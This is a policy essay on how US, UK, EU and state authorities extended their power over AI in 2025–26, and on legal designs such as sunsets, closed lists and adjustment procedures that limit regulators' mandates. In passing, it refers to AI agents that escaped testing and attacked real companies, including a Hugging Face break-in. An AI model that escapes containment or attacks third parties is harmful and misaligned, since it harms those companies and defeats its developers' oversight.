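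In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. In his view, a company that has watched the government force a competitor's product off the market will treat a "request" as an order. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that one president secretly controls the standards, the early access and the release dates.

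The argument against calling this licensing is that no law requires developers to ask permission. A separate article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Courts offer less protection than this suggests, because a company losing revenue every day has good reason to negotiate rather than sue. The June order lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take to get a first ruling.

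The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) contends that in June even the administration did not know what standards a developer had to meet. An unwritten requirement is the opposite of an escalation trigger, because companies can't prepare for it and officials can change it without anyone noticing.

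### Would a narrow regulator have prevented this?

One of Ball's readers feared that if no AI agency existed, a scandal would bring a worse law. The reader compared AI to earlier new media, which had repeatedly caused moral panics and calls for restrictions. Ball called the concern reasonable but preferred more limited remedies than a permanent agency, such as targeted interventions by the attorney general.

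In June 2026, the United States had no federal AI regulator with binding powers, and officials alarmed by Mythos improvised with export law. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, complained that nobody had done the preparatory work or hired the necessary experts, and called the approval process "almost vibes-based".

However, the government had an expert AI body, the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI, which apparently examined the model days before the order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests mattered little. A narrow agency may therefore do little to prevent improvised decisions unless the law requires other officials to wait for its findings.

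California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a narrow law, but the governor still issued an executive order that year setting standards for companies that sell AI to the state. R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* (2026) objects that the order applies the same criteria to a tool that summarises meeting notes as to one that predicts crime. It adds that SB 1047, unlike the order, went through hearings and votes. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) describes purchasing power as faster than legislation, which makes it attractive to a governor who wants to act quickly.

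### The Pentagon and the trade commission

The Pentagon used its power as a customer much more aggressively. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in February 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models endangered national security. The worry has some basis, because a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that the supplier won't change the model's behavior out of disapproval of the mission.

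The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's security argument. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

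The majority's reasoning could apply to almost every AI company, since nearly all of them can alter the models they run for their customers. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, officials could use the designation against any developer whose contract terms they disliked. A court could limit this by requiring evidence that the company was likely to interfere.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has moved more conventionally. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company warned investors that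 the inquiry might force it to change its models' design.

Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) power over "unfair or deceptive" practices in 1938. If a developer falsely tells customers that its agents run in sealed test environments, checking that claim is part of the FTC's ordinary work and doesn't expand its mandate. Enforcing safety promises does, however, give companies a reason to promise less. The FTC's power over unfair practices is broader. It covers practices that cause consumers substantial injury which they can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. Officials could use that test to start judging whether a model's design is acceptable, which Congress has never asked them to do.

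### The institutes

While older agencies found new uses for their powers, the American institute created specifically for AI was weakened. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by claiming that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. No statute defines the institute's tasks, so the secretary could change them without a vote.

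In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the US centre for AI safety, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to Lutnick. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The official reason was that publication would pause while the administration carried out the June executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research by November.

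The US AI testing centre's work didn't shrink in the same way. It kept testing models, and CyberScoop reported that the White House relied on it more to judge which models were a real advance in dangerous capabilities. But control over the results shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to transfer three senior officials. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The president's advisers may now give its tests more weight, but the public is less able to check whether a decision was based on them.

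Britain narrowed the remit of its AI institute without weakening the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. Developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, although neither institute can order a company to do anything.

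Both changes fit Liu's finding that a body's work tends to follow the interests of its most powerful overseer. They also show that a small agency without a statute is easy to redirect. Ball expected politicians to reward a cooperative AI agency with more authority, but the White House got what it wanted from CAISI without expanding its authority.

### Europe expands and delays

European legislators both loosened and tightened the AI Act in a single amendment, the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the law, only weeks before the scandal over Grok's images began. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, also bans "nudification" apps, which make sexualised images of people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December. As Ball's reader predicted, a scandal led to new restrictions,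 but they were narrow and legislators voted on them.

The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. Critics can reply that the delay leaves job applicants and others without protection for longer, and that the legislature, having postponed the duties once, may do so again.

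A dispute over the Act's research exemption could change the Commission's mandate more than the amendment did. The Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

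The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the exemption seems to fit. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. The lawyers could answer that an accidental escape doesn't count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The argument for the exemption is much weaker where the model was already on sale.

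If the lawyers are right, the Commission can do little about a dangerous model until its developer releases it, and by then the model may already have attacked someone. If they are wrong, the Commission gains some oversight of research that legislators apparently meant to leave alone. Courts may have to decide, unless legislators amend the exemption first.

### Old powers and new agencies

| Change, 2025–26 | Source of the power | Effect on the mandate |
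|---|---|---|
| Export order against Anthropic | General export law | Wider in practice, and possibly drift |
| Pentagon's supply-chain designation | General procurement law | Wider in practice, and contested in court |
| FTC inquiries | General consumer law | An old task in a new industry, so far |
| California's purchasing order | The state's general power as a buyer | Wider, by executive decision |
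| Changes at CAISI | No statute | Less independent and less public |
| Changes at Britain's institute | No statute | Narrower subject, with strong resources |
| EU ban on nudification apps | An amendment to an AI law | Wider, by vote |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | The same amendment | Narrower for now, by vote |

In the United States, officials expanded AI governance by using older general powers, while the specialised AI body lost independence. Ball correctly expected officials to stretch their existing powers, but he was wrong about which officials would do it. He also expected the pressure to come from different people. Cabinet members, presidential advisers and a large technology company had far more to do with the export order and the designation than teachers or doctors defending their jobs, whom nobody has linked to either decision.

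This record is still a poor test of his forecast about AI agencies, because the United States had no AI regulator with binding powers whose mandate could expand. The record also covers only two years of a 10-to-20-year forecast, and one administration's dispute with one company may explain two of the three American expansions in the table.

Government power over AI will probably keep growing, but unevenly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, until a frightening event created a sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. Unless Congress has acted by then, officials will again use whichever general law gives them the most discretion. The new office under New York's RAISE Act may be the first American test of Ball's forecast. It can't change the law's thresholds, so it would need another way to start asking developers about homework.

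## Which design features limit expansion, and what do they cost?

New York's legislators could keep their new office from extending its authority to homework by listing the only dangers it may act on, setting an end date for its powers, letting companies challenge it in court, or barring it from spending money on schools. Governments have tried all of these limits on other agencies. Most of them also make it harder for an agency to respond to unexpected dangers.

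### A closed list of dangers

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* describes a body that would deal only with catastrophic risks from AI. Its mandate would exclude privacy, bias and market regulation, because countries are unlikely to agree on them. Yet Bayer expects the body could later develop branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. Governments that joined because the mandate was narrow might object to these additions, so the charter would need to specify who can expand it.

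American surveillance law shows how much a closed list can restrain officials. Until 2001, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let investigators obtain business records only from transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Section 215 of the Patriot Act replaced that list with "any tangible things". Officials could not have stretched the old list to cover the telephone records of most Americans, but within five years they were using the new wording to collect them.

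The old list also left out fertiliser dealers' records, which matter if someone is building a bomb. Anthropic's draft bill similarly omits chemical weapons from its list. Legislators are more likely to miss a danger when they name the dangers more precisely.

### Section 215 and its expiry dates

Congress attached a sunset clause to Section 215.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Congress enacts Section 215, to expire at the end of 2005 |
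| 2005–06 | Congress extends it and requires the records to be "relevant" to an investigation |
| May 2006 | A secret court starts ordering phone companies to hand over records in bulk |
| 2009–11 | Congress extends Section 215 four more times |
| June 2013 | *The Guardian* reveals the programme, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden |
| May 2015 | A federal appeals court rules that Section 215 never authorised it |
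| June 2015 | Section 215 expires for a day, and Congress revives it in a narrower form |
| March 2020 | Section 215 expires again |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected most Americans' call records, but not the content of their calls. A secret court renewed the programme's authorisation about every 90 days, so judges had probably approved it around 30 times before the public heard of it. Until August 2013, the court had written no opinion explaining why the programme was legal, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report*.

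Bulk collection is a much clearer case of mandate drift than the IMF's climate work. Some members of Congress received classified briefings, but Congress never openly debated or voted on the practice. Congress extended the law four times between 2009 and 2011, but these sunset reviews did not stop the drift, because reviewers can examine only what they know about.

The expiry date became useful to opponents once the programme was public. Three of the oversight board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, according to the extracts in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. Because of the sunset clause, supporters had to bargain for a new law to keep the collection,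 whereas opponents would otherwise have needed a new law to end it.

*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes the result. Investigators now had to name a specific person, account, address or device, and could no longer ask for everything from one phone company or one state. In terrorism cases, if Alice had called Bob and Bob had called Charles, an order naming Alice's number could produce the records of both calls. In 2018 the NSA announced that it had to delete three years of records from even this narrower programme, because phone companies had sent data it had no authority to receive.

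In 2020 the House and Senate each passed a bill to extend Section 215 but never agreed on a common text. The power therefore expired because of a dispute over wider reforms, as EFF, a digital rights group, recounts, and not because Congress had judged it useless. Two other provisions expired with it, including one that let wiretaps follow a suspect who kept changing phones, which had little to do with bulk collection. Investigations that had begun before the deadline could keep using the expired powers.

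### Do sunsets usually end anything?

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary laws it studied in Israel had expired, although many people assume that legislatures routinely renew such laws.

American states mostly use sunsets to review agencies and licensing boards, and they end far fewer than they review. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in 11 states, which eliminated 104 boards or laws (21 per cent). Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, the share was about 11 per cent. At that rate, about 70 per cent of boards reviewed every eight years would survive 24 years.

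The work of some eliminated boards also continues under another body. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and moved the work to a committee of the nursing board. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programmes abolished outright and another 54 merged or transferred.

The Texas commission also credits itself with saving $17 for every dollar it receives. Baugus and Bose cite a doctoral thesis that compared states with and without sunset laws and found no significant difference in their spending. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* associates these laws with a 27 per cent rise in GDP per person within ten years. That figure is far too large to believe, and the institute concedes that a subset of states drives the largest estimates. It suggests,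 more plausibly, that agencies eventually learn how to survive a review.

An expiry date has little effect if activities can continue after it passes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 federal funding authorizations that had expired before 2026. Congress still provided $494 billion in 2026 for activities under 512 of them, since it often waives its own rules against such funding.

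Sunset clauses can even help a mandate expand. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests use the sunset process to increase the state's size and scope. Legislators must pass a bill to renew an agency, and that bill is a convenient place to add new tasks.

A temporary power may also be easier to approve than a permanent one. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that sunsets affect whether lawmakers reach the compromises they need to pass a law. If people accept a power because it is temporary and then renew it because it exists, the sunset clause helps expand power instead of limiting it. Legal scholars call this the "sunset paradox".

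Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, tested both halves of the paradox on Israeli adults. The 1,206 respondents read about a policy letting interrogators use physical force on terrorism suspects. Among those told the policy was new, 59 per cent approved of it, compared with 75 per cent of those told it was already in force. Whether it had been in force for six months or five years made no difference. The researchers did not tell respondents that the policy worked.

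The other half of the paradox was weaker. Respondents who saw only a temporary version approved it about as often as those who saw only a permanent one. When another group could choose, 44 per cent wanted the policy for a limited time, 18 per cent wanted it permanently and 39 per cent rejected it. The respondents were members of the public judging one hypothetical policy, and legislators may behave differently. But the results favour Motsenok and colleagues' suggestion to require a larger majority for renewal than for the original vote. That rule would make a useful power more likely to lapse by accident, as the wiretap provision did.

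### Courts

Judges can limit a mandate by refusing to read a law as broadly as officials do. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the 2015 appeal over the phone records, the government argued that every record was relevant because any of them might prove useful later. The judges replied that the law required relevance to a particular investigation, and that the government had not identified one. They pointed out that the same reasoning would let the government collect everyone's medical and financial records. They accepted that terrorism might justify such a large change, but expected Congress to make it after "substantial debate" and in "unmistakable language".

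The Supreme Court has turned a similar idea into the major questions doctrine. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it, and a plausible reading of vague words isn't enough. In January 2022 the court blocked a rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. The agency that issued the rule was responsible for safety at work, and the majority considered Covid a general risk of daily life. In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the court used the doctrine's name for the first time in a majority opinion. It held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

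In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court also ended *Chevron* deference. For 40 years, judges who found a law ambiguous had accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if they preferred another. Now they have to decide for themselves which reading is best. Suppose the AI Safety Office may act against models that "assist" in making biological weapons, and its director applies this to a tutoring model that teaches school biology. She would now have to persuade the judge that her reading of the law is the best one, where under *Chevron* a reasonable one was enough.

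Neither doctrine would do much to limit the director's power over the reporting threshold. In *Loper Bright* the court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion. When it does, judges mainly check that the agency has stayed within that grant and reasoned properly. A judge has almost nothing to check if the law lets the director set the threshold "at any level she considers appropriate". But if she may change it only to keep up with better training methods, much as the European Commission may under its delegated acts, a judge can at least check whether training methods have improved.

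Court review is slow and depends on someone knowing what to challenge. The appeals court ruled nine years after bulk collection began under Section 215 and almost two years after the leak that made a lawsuit possible. The phone companies knew about the orders but had little reason to challenge them, because the law protected them from liability if they complied.

Critics of the major questions doctrine, including dissenting Supreme Court justices, say that judges decide what counts as "major" and can use the doctrine to strike down rules they dislike. It is also a particular problem for AI because Congress will seldom have foreseen a new danger clearly enough to mention it. An agency relying on an old law may therefore lose in court when the danger is both new and large.

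### Money and staff

A cap on total spending limits how much an agency does, but the agency can still expand into new subjects. The IMF, for example, took up climate and gender while its budget hardly grew.

A ban on spending for a particular purpose is more effective. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It also took away $2.6 million, the amount the agency had recently spent on firearm research. The ban did not mention research, but CDC managers largely stopped funding firearm studies for fear of losing more money. Congress did not provide new money for them until the 2020 budget.

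The clause succeeded by the standard of its supporters, who had accused the CDC of campaigning against guns. Its critics blame it for more than two decades of missing research on a common cause of death. It stopped much more than it prohibited, which is likely whenever managers can't tell where the limit lies. If a legislature barred the AI Safety Office from spending on education policy, the office would probably never open a schools unit, but it might also hesitate to investigate a tutoring model that helped a pupil make a pathogen.

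### Separating monitoring from enforcement

The office in the example got its schools unit because developers didn't want to quarrel with someone who could halt their models. If a separate body had collected the reports, developers could have refused the extra page.

Separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes can also produce better reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend pilots' licences, asked pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots distrusted the scheme, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to receive the reports and remove the names. It has since collected more than two million reports. An AI company might be more willing to describe an escaped agent to a body that can't fine it.

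The drawback is that the body that sees the danger can't require anyone to fix it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents but can only recommend changes. For decades it urged railways to install equipment that automatically stops a train before a collision. Congress made this compulsory in October 2008, a month after a crash in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues find the same weakness in AI, where different parties have the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them.

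A duty to reply can provide part of that connection. The US Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it rejects them. For a model already in use, the enforcing body would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps ten days.

### De-escalation rules

In March 2002 the American government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. The government published no rule for lowering the level, and in nine years it never fell to either of the two lowest colours. An official who lowered it would have taken the blame for the next attack, while leaving it alone carried little personal risk. The system that replaced the scale in April 2011 gives each alert an end date, although officials can issue another alert.

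A rule that lifts a measure automatically may lift it too soon. In the AI Safety Office's ladder, the audit ends after two consecutive repeat tests give a ratio below two. If a model's true ratio is 2.3 and each test uses 200 novices, about 27 per cent of tests will give a result below two by chance, so the first two repeat tests will wrongly end the audit about 7 per cent of the time. If the developer can order a test every month, the chance of two consecutive low results at some point in the year rises to about 50 per cent. A limit of two repeat tests a year would prevent this, but a developer that had fixed its model could then have to wait months to prove it.

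### Published reasons

A legislature could borrow from guided discretion in banking and require the director to publish her reasons whenever she changes a threshold. If she lowered it to 10²⁴ FLOP because smaller models had begun to help novices with pathogens, she would have to present the test results. A director who used that risk as a pretext for regulating tutoring would have to find or fabricate such results.

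False reasons sometimes come to light. In 2018 the American commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, supposedly to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question long before anyone mentioned voting rights, and had looked for a department that would request it. In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the explanation was "contrived", and the question did not appear on the 2020 census. But the case depended on documents the government disclosed during a lawsuit, and a more careful official might have left less evidence.

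Publishing reasons takes time, and in this field it can also help attackers. A director who explains exactly which small models can guide someone to a pathogen has told attackers which models to use. For companies' decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a supervisor read the full record and the public read a summary. The same arrangement would suit regulators. The evidence may be secret for a stated reason and period, but the record's existence must be public. Under such a rule, Americans would have known by 2006 that a court had made a decision about phone records, even if they could not have read it.

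### The Montreal Protocol

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can easily tighten the limits on gases already on its list through an "adjustment". Adding a gas to the list is harder because it requires an amendment.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Limits, deadlines and ozone ratings for listed gases | The list itself, or other duties |
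| Decision | Consensus or, as a last resort, a qualified majority | Consensus or, as a last resort, a two-thirds majority, followed by ratification |
| Who must comply | Every member | Only members that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after formal notice | Once enough members have ratified it |

Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, members must base an adjustment on scientific, technical and economic assessments, and they must receive the proposal at least six months before they vote. Two thirds of those voting must agree. At first, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the gases the treaty controls, which gave the largest consumers great power to block a change. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this condition with a requirement that the two thirds include a majority of the developing countries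 and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose limits on the other.

Adjustments let members tighten the Montreal Protocol quickly. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in November 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the 1992 adjustments bound all members, and they took effect ten months after the decision.

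Some adjustments were small. Industrial countries could use a limited quantity of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do. Each country's cap was its HCFC use in 1989 plus 3.1 per cent of its CFC use that year. In 1995 the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the 3.1 per cent to 2.8. For a country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 1989, both weighted by the harm they do to ozone, the cap fell from 5,100 tonnes to 4,800. A country could not opt out of the change without leaving the treaty.

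The Kigali Amendment is an example of the slower route. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the banned gases and barely harm ozone, but they warm the climate. Governments first proposed adding them to the Montreal Protocol in 2009 and agreed to do so in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in January 2019. China accepted it in 2021 and the United States ratified it in 2022. The amendment added climate to the treaty's purpose as well as new gases to its list, and each country decided for itself whether to accept it. Once a country has joined, the other members can tighten its HFC limits by adjustment.

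The protocol is a strong precedent, but its two-thirds vote is untested because members have always made adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, but nobody knows how a large country would react to being outvoted.

### Could AI rules copy the split?

A legislature or a treaty could let officials tighten the rules quickly for listed dangers but require a vote or ratification to add a new danger to the list. The AI Safety Office could then lower the audit ratio from 2 to 1.5 on its scientists' advice, but only legislators could add cyberattacks or loss of control to its mandate.

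Tightening controls without widening their scope is easier for ozone than for AI. Anyone with the right equipment can tell whether a gas is on the list, while people can argue for years about whether a model that explains virology "assists" with weapons. A stricter limit on CFCs also doesn't bring unrelated businesses under the treaty. Lowering a compute threshold can also widen the law's scope, for example by covering a tutoring company for the first time. One remedy is to let the director move the threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and to require a vote for anything outside that range.

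New kinds of danger pose a more serious difficulty. An adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect if a meeting comes at the right time. If AI capability doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in that year. The Kigali Amendment took 26 months to go from agreement to effect, after seven years of negotiation. At that rate, capability would have doubled 14 times during the negotiation and then grown about twentyfold before the amendment took effect. The split works best for dangers that people already understand, unlike the Hugging Face break-in.

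American drug law has a partial solution. Since 1984 the attorney general has been able to temporarily place a new drug under the strictest controls if it is an imminent hazard to public safety. Such an order now lasts two years and can be extended once, for a year. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to control a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, because makers kept altering the molecule to avoid existing controls. Congress extended the order several times and made the controls permanent in July 2025.

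An AI law could let the office list a new danger for 12 months, but only for the lighter measures, reports and audits. Legislators would then have to add the danger to the law or let the listing lapse. The fentanyl order suggests that they would often extend the listing before deciding, but they would at least hold public votes on both.

### Two laws in two futures

The drawbacks of each approach depend on how the danger develops. The three-step rule, for example, could be rigid or flexible. In the rigid version, only the legislature could change a threshold or add a danger, and a new law would take 18 months. In the flexible version, the director could do either within 30 days. Neither version would expire.

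In the first future, danger grows faster than expected. When the law starts, a model that doubles novices' success takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but the compute needed falls by two thirds every year. After about eight months, developers can build such a model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and don't have to report it. Under the rigid version, legislators notice after a year and start work on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which seems at the time to leave a wide margin. Their law takes effect in month 30. By month 33, a dangerous model needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new threshold takes 18 months to put in place and covers such models for less than three.

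Under the flexible version, the director cuts the threshold to 10²⁴ in month nine, which would be low enough for about another four years. But the office then receives 400 reports a year instead of 20, and its staff can study only 50. Unless they can guess which to read first, a report on a dangerous model has a one in eight chance of being studied.

In the second future, the danger never comes, and novices do hardly better with a model than with a search engine. The rigid version still becomes more burdensome, because as chips get cheaper, the number of harmless models that pass 10²⁶ FLOP each year rises from 20 to 300. Few legislators will spend time on a bill to raise a threshold that most voters have never heard of. Under the flexible version, the director could raise the threshold in a month, but then her staff would have little to do. Ball feared an idle agency like this, and the director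 has the power to find it other work.

| | Danger grows fast | Danger never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid version | Misses dangerous models for 22 months, and again soon afterwards | Covers more and more harmless models |
| Flexible version | Acts in time, but collects more reports than it can read | Leaves an idle office free to choose new tasks |

A mixed version would combine several of the features above. The director could move the threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP if she published her reasons. She could also list a new danger for one year, but only to require reports and audits. The whole law would expire after five years. In the first future, she could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ in month eight. That would work until month 33, giving legislators 25 months to pass a law that takes 18 months to pass.

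If the compute needed fell by 90 per cent a year instead of by two thirds, she would reach the bottom of her range within 16 months, and legislators would have only a year between the first missed model and the next. If an agent escaped and someone had to stop it that week, the office could demand a report and an audit but could not order a halt, because loss of control would be only provisionally on its list. Officials would look for another law, as they did in June 2026.

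In the second future, the mixed version would come up for renewal in year five. Motsenok's respondents were more willing to keep an existing policy, even with no evidence that it worked, and legislators may be too. But the legislators would have five years of published test results, all showing that the models made little difference.
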